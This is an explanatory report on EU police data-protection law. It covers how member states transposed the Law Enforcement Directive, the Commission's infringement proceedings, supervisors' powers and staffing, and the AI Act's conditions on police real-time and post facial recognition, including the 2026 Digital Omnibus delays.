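# Police data protection in the EU and what it predicts for oversight of police AI

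## Two data-protection laws and the AI Act's rules for police

Data-protection law in the European Union (EU) has two main parts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies, associations and most public bodies handle personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED) governs how police, prosecutors and prisons handle personal data when dealing with crime. The EU adopted both in April 2016, and both took effect in May 2018. In 2024 it added the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a general law on AI systems that, among other things, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places.

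Despite that ban, any member state may pass a national law permitting some police uses, within limits the AI Act sets. The LED also relies on national laws, since each state had to turn the directive's requirements into a police data law. Some of those laws are now eight years old, and their record is the closest thing to evidence about how national laws on police AI will turn out.

### Why police got a directive

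An EU regulation applies directly and in the same terms in every member state from the day it takes effect, and a person can rely on it in court without a national statute. A directive binds each state to a result but leaves the form and wording to national legislators, who must write it into national law by a deadline (transposition). If a state misses the deadline or gets the content wrong, the European Commission can open infringement proceedings, which may end at the Court of Justice.

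The difference affects citizens who ask what data an organisation holds about them. A woman in Lisbon who asks her bank has a right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR, the same right as a bank customer in Helsinki. If she asks the police, her right comes from the Portuguese statute that transposed the LED, and its grounds for refusal may differ from those in the Finnish statute. If Portugal had transposed the LED badly, she could invoke the Directive itself against the police, but only those provisions that are clear and unconditional enough for a court to apply directly. That is hard because several of the LED's provisions leave states a choice. Article 1(3) also allows states to protect her better than the LED requires.

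Before 2016 the EU's only general rules on police data were in a Council framework decision of 2008. They covered data that forces in different countries exchanged, but not files that a force built and used at home. When the member states agreed the Lisbon Treaty in 2007, they attached a declaration that police and criminal justice might need their own data-protection rules because of the nature of the work. Criminal procedure is also largely national. Who may order a search, or how long a police file lasts, varies from state to state, and a directive can accommodate such differences. *Personal data protection* (2016), the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text, gives the first purpose as effective cooperation between police forces and between courts, alongside a high level of protection for individuals.

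### The Directive's main provisions

The LED, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), applies only when a "competent authority" is acting to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences (Articles 1 and 2). A competent authority is a public body with the power to do these tasks, or another body to which national law gives such powers. A police force's staff records fall under the GDPR because the force keeps them as an employer. The LED does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, including national security.

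Under Article 8, police may process personal data only where one of their tasks makes it necessary and a law provides for it. That law must specify at least the objectives, the data and the purposes. Police cannot rely on a "legitimate interest", as a company can.

Article 10 sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, which covers ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sex life, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify a person, such as fingerprints or face templates. Police may use such data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. In addition, a law must authorise the use, someone's vital interests must be at stake, or the person must have plainly made the data public.

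A person may ask the police what data they hold on her, but Article 15 lets states restrict the answer to protect investigations, public security, national security or other people's rights. The police must normally give her written reasons for a refusal, but may omit them where they would undermine the purpose of the restriction. Article 17 then offers indirect access, meaning she can ask the supervisory authority, the independent public body that checks compliance with data-protection law, to look at the file on her behalf. The authority must tell her that it has made the necessary checks and that she may go to court, but it need not tell her what it found.

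Under Article 28, the police must consult that authority before they start a new high-risk filing system, particularly one that uses new technology. The authority has six weeks to advise, and a further month for complex cases. Governments must also consult it when they draft legislation on police data, including laws on facial recognition.

Articles 41 to 44 require each state to have such an authority. It must be free from outside instructions and have enough staff and money, and its members must serve for at least four years. States may give the job to the authority that enforces the GDPR.

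Articles 47 and 57 cover enforcement and are loosely drafted. Every supervisory authority must have access to the data and information it needs, and effective corrective powers "such as, for example" warnings, orders to comply or to delete data, and limits or bans on processing. Because these powers are only examples, a state can read the list as options to choose from. Article 57 requires only that national rules on penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and sets no amounts.

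| Matter | LED | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Directive, with national laws due by 6 May 2018 | Regulation, directly applicable from 25 May 2018 |
| Legal basis | Article 8: a police task and a law that provides for it | Article 6: six grounds, including consent and legitimate interests |
| Sensitive data | Article 10: strict necessity, safeguards and one of three grounds | Article 9: a prohibition with ten exceptions |
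| Access | Articles 14, 15 and 17: direct, or through the supervisor after a refusal | Article 15: direct, though Article 23 permits legal restrictions |
| Consulting the supervisor | Article 28: six weeks, plus one month | Article 36: eight weeks, plus six |
| Independence | Articles 41 to 44 | Articles 51 to 54, in very similar terms |
| Corrective powers | Article 47: three examples | Article 58: ten powers, the same in every state |
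| Penalties | Article 57: each state decides | Article 83: up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |

The GDPR's top maximum fine, the higher of the two figures, applies to breaches of its basic principles, the rules on sensitive data and people's rights. For breaches of organisational duties, such as security or record-keeping, the maximum is €10 million or 2%. Each state decides whether its public bodies can be fined under the GDPR.

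### What the AI Act forbids police to do

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act prohibits the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. The main interpretation so far is the European Commission's, in *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025). The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

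Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, voices or ways of walking with a database. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo only verifies that she is who she claims to be, so the ban does not cover it.

"Real-time" means without significant delay, and the Commission considers a delay significant once the person has probably left the place. A system that checks everyone who walks into a concert against a database is operating in real time. If police run the software over the recording after the concert to find out who started a fight, that is "post" identification, which has separate and lighter rules under the AI Act. A police officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may be breaking the ban.

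Publicly accessible spaces include streets, stations, shops and ticketed stadiums, but not prisons, border checkpoints or websites. The AI Act defines "law enforcement" almost as the LED does, and the definition covers a transport company or sports club when it acts for the police under their instructions.

Only use is unlawful. Companies may sell these systems, and police may install cameras capable of face matching. Police may use them live for three purposes, where this is strictly necessary:

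- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to head off an imminent and specific danger to someone's life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect or offender in a crime that appears in the Act's Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that state.

Annex II has sixteen entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. In one of the Commission's examples, police put a camera at the entrances to a city festival and compare every visitor with a list of wanted people. The Commission considers this unlawful even if some of those people are wanted for drug trafficking, because the police are only hoping to catch someone. It does not consider the comparison unlawful if police have a photograph of one man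 wanted for trafficking under a European Arrest Warrant and have reason to expect him there.

A search for a missing person can fall under either of the two data-protection laws. If a state treats the search for a vulnerable adult as an administrative matter and no crime is involved, the GDPR governs the search and the ban does not apply.

The third exception depends on national criminal law. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas criticise this in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), noting that the EU has no common definition of the listed offences. The list includes crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, which they noted Germany and Spain had written into national law but Italy had not. The same live search could therefore be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

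### The conditions, in the order police would meet them

The Commission reads the three exceptions as giving police no legal basis by themselves, so live use is illegal in any state that has not passed a law allowing it. Under Article 5(5), that law must set out how police request an authorisation, who issues it and who supervises its use. It must also specify which of the three purposes and which offences it covers. The state must send these rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them but does not need its approval. States may adopt stricter rules than the AI Act's or keep the full ban. The digital-rights network EDRi urged campaigners to press for this in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024).

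Next the police force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (Articles 5(2) and 27). It describes the system and the database behind it, how long and how often the force expects to use it, who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will check the results and where people can complain. The LED already requires a data-protection impact assessment, which is about the handling of personal data. The fundamental rights assessment also covers matters such as freedom of assembly and the presumption of innocence. It is a general document, which the force writes before it first uses the system. Giannini and Tas report that civil society groups have complained that nobody outside the police has to be involved.

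The force must also register the system in an EU database (Articles 5(2) and 49). Police entries go into a closed section that only the Commission and national supervisors can read. In an emergency, the force can register the system soon after use. The Commission suggests that 24 hours might be reasonable where a gunman is at large.

Police must then obtain authorisation for each use (Article 5(3)). They must submit a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. It may authorise the use only if objective evidence or clear indications satisfy it that the use is necessary, proportionate, and confined to the shortest period, the smallest area and the fewest people. Following a 2021 judgment on access to phone records, the Commission considers that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to give this authorisation.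 The police therefore assess necessity in general terms in the impact assessment, and the court or authority assesses it on the facts of the case.

Police may use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual" (Article 5(2)). Giannini and Tas object that "targeted" is vague and could include people who are not formally suspects. The Commission's interpretation partly supports their objection. It rules out general crime prevention, but if police know that a terrorist group plans an attack and do not know who will carry it out, they may load the faces of the whole group.

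In an urgent case the police may switch the system on first and ask for authorisation within 24 hours. The Commission limits this to cases where asking beforehand was objectively impossible. If the request is refused, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. According to the Commission, that includes the watchlist if they built it for that search. If the police challenge the refusal, a trustee can keep the data until the final decision.

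Even with an authorisation, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output.

Afterwards the police must send a notice of each use to the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act (Article 5(4)). The notice leaves out sensitive operational details. Both bodies report to the Commission every year on a common template that includes the number of requests decided and the results (Article 5(6)). The Commission then publishes annual aggregate figures (Article 5(7)). The LED doesn't require anyone to count how often police use a particular kind of processing or how often a judge refuses. If states comply with the AI Act, Europeans will know more about police use of live facial recognition than about most police databases.

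Under recital 38 of the AI Act, the Act's rules on live identification take precedence over Article 10 of the LED where both apply. Giannini and Tas warned that this might let police escape the consequences of poor transposition. Many states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had merely copied Article 10 into national law, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's supervisors, holds that a copy is too vague to authorise biometric processing. The Commission's insistence on a dedicated national law removes most of this risk for live use, as the two scholars partly concede. It does not reduce the risk for searches of recordings, where the outcome still depends on the quality of each state's LED law.

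### Searching recordings

Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, investigators who use "post" identification to look for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, for permission either beforehand or within 48 hours. They can ask afterwards even when there is no emergency. The administrative authority does not have to be independent, as it does for live use, but a court must be able to review its decisions. Investigators do not need permission for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence.

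These searches are not limited to a list of serious crimes either. Each must be linked to a specific offence, the threat of one, or the search for a specific missing person, and untargeted searches with no such link are unlawful. Police must record each use in the case file, show the record to supervisors on request, and send both supervisors an annual report. As with live use, police cannot base a decision against anyone on the output alone.

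It is doubtful that recordings deserve the lighter treatment. Giannini and Tas argue that a search of stored footage can intrude more than a live one, because it draws on more material and police can take their time over it. A demonstrator might fear being identified months after the march. EDRi has gone further and described post identification as in effect banned until a state updates its law to meet the AI Act's conditions. Article 26(10) does not support this, because it does not require an enabling law as Article 5(5) does. Article 10 of the LED supports EDRi's conclusion better, since it does require a law that authorises the use of face templates.

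### Fines on public bodies, Ireland and Denmark

The AI Act's highest fines, for forbidden practices, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Police may never face them, because under Article 99(8) each state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, as under the GDPR. The LED specifies no fines, so under all three laws a police force's exposure to fines depends on national law.

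Ireland and Denmark are partly outside the system. The EU treaties give them special positions on police and criminal justice cooperation, which affect how the treaty article on data protection applies to them. The AI Act's police biometrics rules rest on that article. Under Recitals 40 and 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Denmark is not bound by the ban on live identification, the conditions in Article 5(2) to (6), the rule on recordings in Article 26(10), or parts of the prohibitions on predicting crime from a person's profile and on sorting people by biometric traits. The same provisions do not bind Ireland where it has stayed out of the EU cooperation measures to which they would attach.

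The GDPR applies in full in Denmark and Ireland. The LED came with similar opt-outs, but Denmark chose to adopt it as part of the rules of the border-free Schengen area, and Ireland wrote it into its Data Protection Act 2018. Danish police, and in most cases Irish police, can use live facial recognition without the kind of enabling law the AI Act requires, but they still need a legal basis under their national versions of the LED.

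### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's first amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They did not change the ban on live biometric identification or its conditions, which have applied since 2 February 2025.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones all duties for systems in the Act's "high-risk" category, which includes police biometrics, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 26(10) is one of those duties, so for now only national LED laws govern police searches of recordings. The delay also applies to the Article 14 rule that two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

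Article 5(2) already makes an impact assessment a condition of live use, but Article 27, which sets out what the assessment must contain, is among the delayed provisions. In its 2025 guidelines the Commission asked forces to follow Article 27 in the meantime, expecting the wait to end in August 2026. That interim request now has to cover another sixteen months.

Older systems get even more time. A high-risk system already in service before December 2027 comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring theirs into line. More copies of the same model may go into service on the same terms. On that wording, a police force that buys face-matching software next spring could search recordings until 2030 without the authorisation that Article 26(10) describes. The extra time does not apply to the ban on live identification.

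### One face, four users

Suppose a camera in a perfume shop films a man as he slips a bottle into his coat.

The shop's recording is ordinary personal data under the GDPR, and the shop can usually justify keeping it for a short time to deal with theft. If it runs software that turns his face into a template to recognise him next time, it is processing sensitive data, which Article 9 forbids unless an exception applies. Asking every customer for explicit consent is hardly practical, so the shop would need a national law permitting such systems. It could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for a breach. The Commission considers the AI Act's ban inapplicable because the shop acts on its own behalf. EDRi disagrees and considers remote identification by anyone other than the police already prohibited. The Commission's reading fits the wording of Article 5(1)(h) better, but in practice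 the GDPR will often lead to the result EDRi wants.

The shop hands the recording to the police, who compare the man's face with their database of earlier suspects. The national LED law now applies. It must authorise face matching specifically enough, and the search must be strictly necessary, which is debatable when the case concerns one bottle of perfume. Once Article 26(10) takes effect, it will add little at this stage, because it requires no authorisation for a first attempt to identify a suspect from footage of the offence. If the police identify him and then search a month of railway station recordings to trace his movements, they will have to request authorisation within 48 hours.

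Police may not use live biometric identification to search for the shoplifter. Theft from a shop is not in Annex II, so no enabling law could permit the search, and the Commission uses a shoplifter as an example of a forbidden search. If he had robbed the shop at gunpoint, the search might be allowed, because armed robbery is on the list. Police with good reason to expect him at a certain station that evening could then apply to a judge, provided that their state had passed an enabling law covering armed robbery.

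An intelligence service that scans the same station for the same face, purely for national security, is outside the GDPR, the LED and the AI Act. Only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights restrain it. If police later use that system to catch an armed robber, the ban applies to them and they need a judge's approval.

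## How member states wrote the Directive into national law

The LED gave member states until 6 May 2018 to write it into national law, and two thirds of them missed the date. In July 2018 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 19 governments, and a year later against one more that had transposed only part of the Directive. Most of these governments then passed laws, and the Commission closed their cases during 2019, except for one that lasted into 2020. These figures come from the Commission's *First report on application and functioning of the Data Protection Law Enforcement* (2022), one of the reviews the LED requires every four years.

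States that wrote the Directive into national law on time could still delay its logging requirement. Article 25 requires police databases to keep logs so that a supervisor can later see who looked up a record and when. Article 63 let states give systems installed before May 2016 until May 2023 to start logging, and in exceptional cases until May 2026. The AI Act similarly gives older systems used by public authorities until 2030 to comply.

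### The fine on Spain

Spain still had no law implementing the Directive when its case reached the Court of Justice. In *Commission v Spain* (C-658/19), decided on 25 February 2021, the Court ordered Spain to pay a lump sum of €15 million, plus €89,000 for each day the breach continued after the judgment. The Court had never imposed both kinds of payment together on a state for failing to transpose a directive. Spain adopted its police data law about three months later.

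A special rule in the EU treaties lets the Commission ask the Court for a financial penalty the first time it sues a state for failing to notify the laws that transpose a directive. Ordinarily, the Commission must first win a judgment establishing the breach, and can return to ask for a penalty only if the state does not put it right. The special rule does not cover a state that has notified a complete law that transposes the directive incorrectly.

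The shortcut will not help much with police AI, because it exists only for directives and the AI Act is a regulation. A state that passes no law on live facial recognition breaks no EU rule, because the ban stays in force there. A state whose law permits too much, for example by letting the investigating prosecutor authorise searches, would face the ordinary procedure, which takes two judgments. The proceedings over defective LED laws are therefore a better guide to how fast the Commission could act, and they have been much slower.

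### Proceedings over incomplete and defective laws

The Commission begins infringement proceedings with a letter of formal notice, which sets out the alleged breach and normally gives the government two months to reply. If the Commission is not satisfied with the reply, it sends a reasoned opinion with a new deadline, and after that it can refer the case to the Court. The Commission sent its first letters about the content of LED laws in 2022, four years after the deadline for writing the Directive into national law.

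| Letter | State | The Commission's objection |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Germany | No transposition for the Federal Police |
| April 2022 | Greece | For most offences, the law does not apply to judicial and prosecuting authorities or to those working under their supervision; further faults on storage limits, legal basis and automated decisions |
| April 2022 | Finland, Sweden | People have no effective remedy before a court |
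| May 2022 | Germany | Several federal and regional laws give supervisors no effective corrective powers |
| July 2026 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Czechia, Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia | Incorrect transposition of the rules on exercising data-protection rights |

The Greek exclusion could cover a large part of ordinary detective work, because police often investigate crimes under a prosecutor's supervision. The gap in Finland and Sweden is narrower. People there could challenge a data protection supervisor's decision in court, but they had no judicial remedy if the supervisor did not handle their complaint or left them without news for three months.

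Germany's Federal Police patrols the country's borders, railway stations and many of its airports. According to the European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026), Germany had still not adopted the measures the Directive requires for this force more than four years after the Commission's first letter. The Commission sent a reasoned opinion on 8 July 2026 and said it might next refer the case to the Court and ask for financial sanctions. It can ask for sanctions in the same referral because Germany has not transposed this part of the Directive at all.

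The other six states received only a first letter that day, eight years after the deadline. Poland's supervisory authority, the Personal Data Protection Office, had already pointed out the same faults. Its *Legislative amendments required to the Act implementing the Law Enforcement Directive* (2026) records that it objected when the government consulted on the draft of the December 2018 police data law, and again during the Commission's evaluations in 2021 and 2025. In April 2026 the office's president, Mirosław Wróblewski, asked the interior and justice ministers to amend the law. The Polish case suggests that a poor national law on facial recognition could be in use for years before the Commission formally intervenes, even if the national supervisor objects to it.

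### What the Commission found in the national texts

For its 2022 report, the Commission worked with an outside contractor to compare the laws that governments had notified. In a chapter headed "A satisfactory transposition", it concluded that national laws largely reflected the LED's core provisions. Many laws simply referred to the matching article of the GDPR for definitions, data breaches or the organisation of the supervisor. Most of the faults the Commission listed were in areas where the LED expects each state to make its own decision.

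Article 5, for example, requires time limits for erasing personal data or for reviewing whether the police still need it. Most national data-protection acts repeat that requirement and leave the number of years to the laws on particular databases. In some states the police set the limits themselves, and some laws give no criteria for the review. A force can therefore decide for itself how long to keep the fingerprints of someone it arrested but never charged.

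States had more difficulty with Article 8, on the legal basis for processing. Most require, in words close to the Directive's, that any processing of personal data be provided for by law, but some omit the requirement that this law specify the data and the purposes. The Commission added that repeating Article 8 in a general act does not authorise any particular use of data. A further law has to name the authority, the public task that justifies the processing, and its purpose.

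The Commission found that most states had made strict necessity a condition for processing sensitive data. A few had added grounds of their own, such as averting a danger to someone's property or protecting the interests of the person concerned. A few laws also mentioned consent. The Commission considers that consent can be an extra safeguard but never the legal basis, presumably because few people feel free to refuse a police officer.

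Every state prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law allows them. Some of the laws that allow them give the person no right to have a human review the case. Some states also define the LED's scope by purposes that Article 1 does not mention, such as threats to public order, and a few exempt certain authorities or kinds of data.

States may now write their own laws under Article 5(5) of the AI Act. A parliament that only copied the Act's three permitted purposes and the sixteen entries of Annex II into a statute would repeat the most common fault of the LED laws, which is to restate a European condition without deciding how it applies to a named authority and a particular system.

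The Commission acknowledged that its evidence was limited. Because so many states had been late to write the LED into national law, there was little experience to report, and some supervisors kept no separate statistics for it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had approached 804 civil society organisations on the Commission's behalf, of which 88 answered, and the Commission could use 17 of the answers.

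### The missing second report

The Commission had to deliver its second report by 6 May 2026, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) noted in January when it sent in the national supervisors' answers to the Commission's questionnaire (EDPB (2026) press release of 19 January). The Commission missed that deadline. On 20 August Poland's supervisor, the Personal Data Protection Office, was still inviting contributions to the evaluation, and its *Public consultation on the so-called Police Directive (Directive 2016/680)* (2026) gives 14 September as the closing date. The report was therefore at least four months late, and in the meantime the July letters were the Commission's most recent judgment on the national laws.

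Some governments want the second report to lead to lighter rules. In a motion to the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of Germany's regional governments, Bavaria praised the LED for harmonising standards but asked the Commission to clarify that typical police processing does not always require an impact assessment. It also proposed special rules for testing AI on real police data. Bavaria submitted the motion on 1 July, a week before the Commission threatened to take Germany to court for not finishing the transposition.

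### The shadow evaluation in five countries

EDRi commissioned its own assessment and published it in May 2026. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, examines Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia. The report covers how each state restricts people's rights to information and access, how it treats sensitive data, whether its police laws provide the legal basis that Article 8 requires, and what rules govern new technology and large-scale data analysis.

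All five states had either drawn the restrictions on access too broadly or added grounds for refusal that the LED does not contain. Some national laws exclude whole categories of data from access, so nobody considers whether disclosure would do harm in a particular case. The researchers think this probably conflicts with Court of Justice case law. Under recital 44 of the LED, each case should be examined individually.

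All five member states had faithfully copied the wording of Article 10, including strict necessity, into national law. Their authorities' practice generally fell short of the conditions the Court has developed for it. The researchers singled out Bulgaria, whose law on police biometric records still conflicted with the Court's rulings when they published.

The five states interpreted Article 8 very differently. Many of their legal bases were too vague, and others were hard to find because governments had put them in administrative decrees or orders that the public could not easily consult. None of the five had a sufficiently detailed legal basis for police analysis of very large datasets. The authorities also disclosed little about such analysis, which limited what the researchers could document.

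A national statute that copies the phrase "strictly necessary" from Article 10 does impose a duty on police officers, who must apply that condition each time they process a fingerprint or a face template, however badly they do so. But the copied text cannot also authorise the processing, so a state can have a faultless general act and still lack a valid legal basis for its facial recognition database.

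EDRi campaigns against police surveillance, which may have influenced its findings. The country reports give the views of the individual researchers, while the concluding report gives EDRi's. Five countries cannot represent all 27 member states, and most of the fieldwork dates from 2023 and 2024, so some national laws may have changed since. The findings about legal texts are easy to check and agree with the Commission's own criticisms from 2022. The Commission has also opened proceedings over the content of the LED laws in at least four of the five countries (Germany, Greece, Bulgaria and Slovenia). The findings about police practice are harder to judge because they depend on what the forces were willing to reveal.

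The evaluation cites an earlier study for the European Parliament, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou and Thomas Marquenie's *Assessment of the implementation of the Law Enforcement Directive* (December 2022), as evidence that states had not implemented the LED correctly and equally. The two works are not wholly independent, since Vogiatzoglou also sat on the committee that reviewed EDRi's research. Under the Court's case law, authorities that have secretly watched someone must tell that person once doing so can no longer harm the investigation. Vogiatzoglou and Marquenie were concerned that the LED itself does not adequately reflect this duty. Article 13 requires police to give people the fuller information about their data only "in specific cases", so a state can copy that phrase into its law and still comply with the Directive.

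EDRi's broader complaint is that EU legislation takes good transposition for granted. In 2024 the EU added facial images to Prüm II, its system for automated searches between national police databases. According to EDRi, the reform assumes that each state handles police data in line with the LED. A weakness in one country's law can then affect people photographed by police in another. The AI Act's rules on searches in recordings rest on the same assumption, at least until December 2027, when the Act's own conditions for them begin to apply.

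### Gaps that supervisors named in 2026

In July 2025 the Commission sent the supervisors of all 27 member states a questionnaire covering January 2022 to August 2025. The EDPB (2026) summarised their answers and rarely names the country that gave each one, but some countries can be identified from the content.

One answer, plainly from Germany, describes new rules on what the supervisor may order the Federal Criminal Police to do. She must first lodge an objection, and can then order a remedy only if the violation is significant and the order is necessary. If she found that officers had searched a database without good reason on a few occasions, Article 47 of the Directive should allow her to order the force to comply. Under the German rules she would have to object first, and the force could then argue that a few searches are not significant. The answer calls both limits incompatible with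 the Directive. For another force, the Federal Police, Germany has not transposed the article on corrective powers at all.

Other gaps concern whole articles of the Directive:

- Four supervisors reported that their state had not implemented Article 17, on indirect access.
- Three reported that their state had not transposed Article 47(5), which should allow them to bring breaches to the attention of the courts and take part in legal proceedings.
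- Eleven cannot impose administrative fines under the LED. The LED does not require states to give them that power, so this is a choice rather than a breach, provided that some other effective penalty exists.

Poland has several of these gaps. Its supervisor cannot impose penalties for breaches of the police data law, and the law does not provide for indirect access. A larger defect is that the law does not apply to personal data in criminal case files. Those files fall only under the code of criminal procedure, which gives people no right to access, correct or erase their data, or to complain to an independent supervisor. Prosecutors' offices supervise their own data handling through units within the same hierarchy. The supervisor, the Personal Data Protection Office, added in *European Commission launches infringement proceedings against Poland* (July 2026) that many provisions repeat the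 Directive in terms too general to count as implementation.

For a law on live facial recognition, the exclusion of case files would matter more than the missing fines, because a match that leads to a prosecution ends up in a case file. In Poland, the person the system picked out would then lose the data-protection rights she could have used to challenge the match. She would have to rely on her rights as a defendant, which she would have only if the prosecutor charged her.

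In Czechia the gap concerned biometric data. The police ran live facial recognition at Prague airport from 2018 until August 2025, when they switched it off after an inspection by the national data protection authority. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues report that the authority also found that Czech legislation itself breached the LED's provisions on biometric data. The system had therefore run under a law that did not meet the conditions of Article 10, although the Commission counted Czechia among the states that had completed transposition.

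Some legislatures have also altered supervisors' powers after transposition. One supervisor reported that an amendment had restored its power to penalise two kinds of infringement, which implies that an earlier change had removed it.

### How far the GDPR avoided these problems

The GDPR did not have to be written into national law, so a customer in Madrid could rely on it against her bank from 25 May 2018. Spain's LED law, which put the corresponding rights against the police into a Spanish statute, came three years later.

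The GDPR also allows national differences. States choose the age, between 13 and 16, from which children can consent to online services on their own. They may also add conditions for the use of genetic, biometric and health data, and restrict people's rights by law for purposes such as public security. A ministry or municipality that processes data for a public task usually needs a basis in national law, as a police force does. According to Table.Media's *GDPR* (2024), the Commission's second GDPR report, from July 2024, found that interpretation and enforcement could be more uniform.

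The GDPR's advantage over the LED is clearest when a state does nothing. If a parliament ignores an option in the GDPR, the general European rule applies, but if it ignores an article of the LED, people have only older national law and the few provisions precise enough for a court to apply directly. For example, Article 58 of the GDPR lets Germany's federal data protection commissioner order a telecommunications company to comply without a German statute, but the commissioner cannot issue such an order to the Federal Police until the Bundestag legislates.

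The AI Act borrows from both the GDPR and the LED. Like the GDPR, its ban on live biometric identification applies even if a national parliament does nothing. Its exceptions, like the LED, need national law, but the conditions on impact assessment, registration and prior authorisation are in the regulation itself, so they apply even if a state fails to copy them. The faults of LED transposition are most likely to recur in the matters that the Act tells states to settle, chiefly who authorises a search, who supervises it and which offences it may be used for.

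### What a comparison of texts leaves out

The number of states that allow fines under the LED is uncertain. In 2022 the Commission counted 18 states whose laws let the supervisor impose them. In three of those, Estonia, Latvia and Austria, the supervisor can fine only individuals, such as employees, or private companies, and not the police force itself. When the supervisors answered the Commission's questionnaire in 2025, 16 said they could impose fines. Nearly all the states may have kept the same law in between, and the figures may differ only because lawyers reading a statute and officials applying it answered the question differently. One supervisor said it could fine a municipality but not a ministry, because the ministry is legally part of the State. Another can fine the police, but only up to a maximum far below the one for other public bodies.

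Courts and officials also interpret the same words differently. In Poland, the courts supervise much of their own data processing. The Personal Data Protection Office found that courts of appeal tend to interpret the police data law's exclusions broadly, while regional and district courts sometimes interpret them narrowly. Whether the law protects someone's file can therefore depend on which court holds it, which a table of national provisions would not show.

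Twenty-three states have written Article 17, on indirect access, into law, but their statutes don't show whether anyone uses it, how many people have heard of it, how long a check takes, or what happens when the supervisor finds an error. A country with a poorly drafted statute may still protect people better than one that copied the Directive exactly, if its supervisory authority has more staff.

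The latest research has therefore moved from legal texts to practice. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Law Enforcement Directive* (September 2026) examines how the rules are applied in all member states. It highlights difficulties with how well authorities understand and follow the rules, the role and resources of data protection officers inside police forces, and the effectiveness of supervision.

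## What supervisors report about their powers, staff and orders

Supervisory authorities see how the LED works more closely than almost anyone outside the police, because they inspect the databases and handle the complaints. Their fullest account so far is the EDPB's summary of their answers to the Commission's questionnaire, which the EDPB adopted on 15 January 2026. It covers how many people they assigned to this work from January 2022 to August 2025, what they could order, and how often they issued orders.

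Twenty-four of the 27 authorities consider their corrective powers effective. But 17 called their resources for work under the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) insufficient, and only six recorded any order that limited or banned processing.

### Who answered and what they could count

Every member state replied, and the EDPB published the completed forms online under the heading *Individual replies from data protection supervisory authorities*. Each form is titled *Report on the application of the LED under Article 62 LED* (2026). Most of the national figures below come from the forms for Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden.

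The replies come from different kinds of bodies. Belgium's came from the Supervisory Body for Police Information, which oversees the police, while a separate general data protection authority covers companies and most other public bodies. The EDPB merged the answers of Germany's federal and regional authorities into one, although some of them could not supply all the figures.

Many authorities had not kept the statistics that the Commission wanted. Estonia's authority does not record whether an inspection fell under the LED or the GDPR, so it left the rows for inspections and complaints blank. The Belgian supervisor could not say how many of its inspections had begun with a complaint, because it did not have the staff to reopen every file. Complaint figures exist for 24 states. The EDPB presents many results as bar charts that omit any authority without data, so an authority may be missing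 from a chart because it did not keep count.

The EDPB reports that 11 authorities received more complaints and 15 received fewer. But the authorities were asked only whether complaints had increased, so the 15 presumably include countries where the number stayed about the same.

The authorities were also describing their own performance, and nobody checked their answers. They had a reason to stress their lack of money, because the Commission would read their replies, and perhaps a reason to describe their own powers as adequate.

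### Staff and money

The 17 authorities that called their resources insufficient cited the number of complaints, the inspections that EU law requires, and the audits that come with new EU databases such as the Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings by non-EU travellers. The EDPB concluded that most supervisors still have too few staff and too little money.

The six national replies show how much the numbers differ. Except for staff, the figures cover the whole 44 months.

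| Country | Staff on the LED, 2025 | Share of all staff | Complaints | Own-initiative inspections | Orders to comply | Orders limiting processing | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium (police supervisor) | 11 | 81% | 135 | 53 | 7 | 11 | None |
| Croatia | 0 | No figure | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Estonia | 2 | 6% | Not counted | Not counted | 1 (2025 only) | 0 (2025 only) | No figure |
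| Ireland | 7 | 2.5% | 119 | 6 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Netherlands | Not counted | Not counted | 153 | 2 | 1 | 0 | €50,000 |
| Sweden | 6 | 3.8% | 217 | 7 | 4 | 0 | €26,000 |

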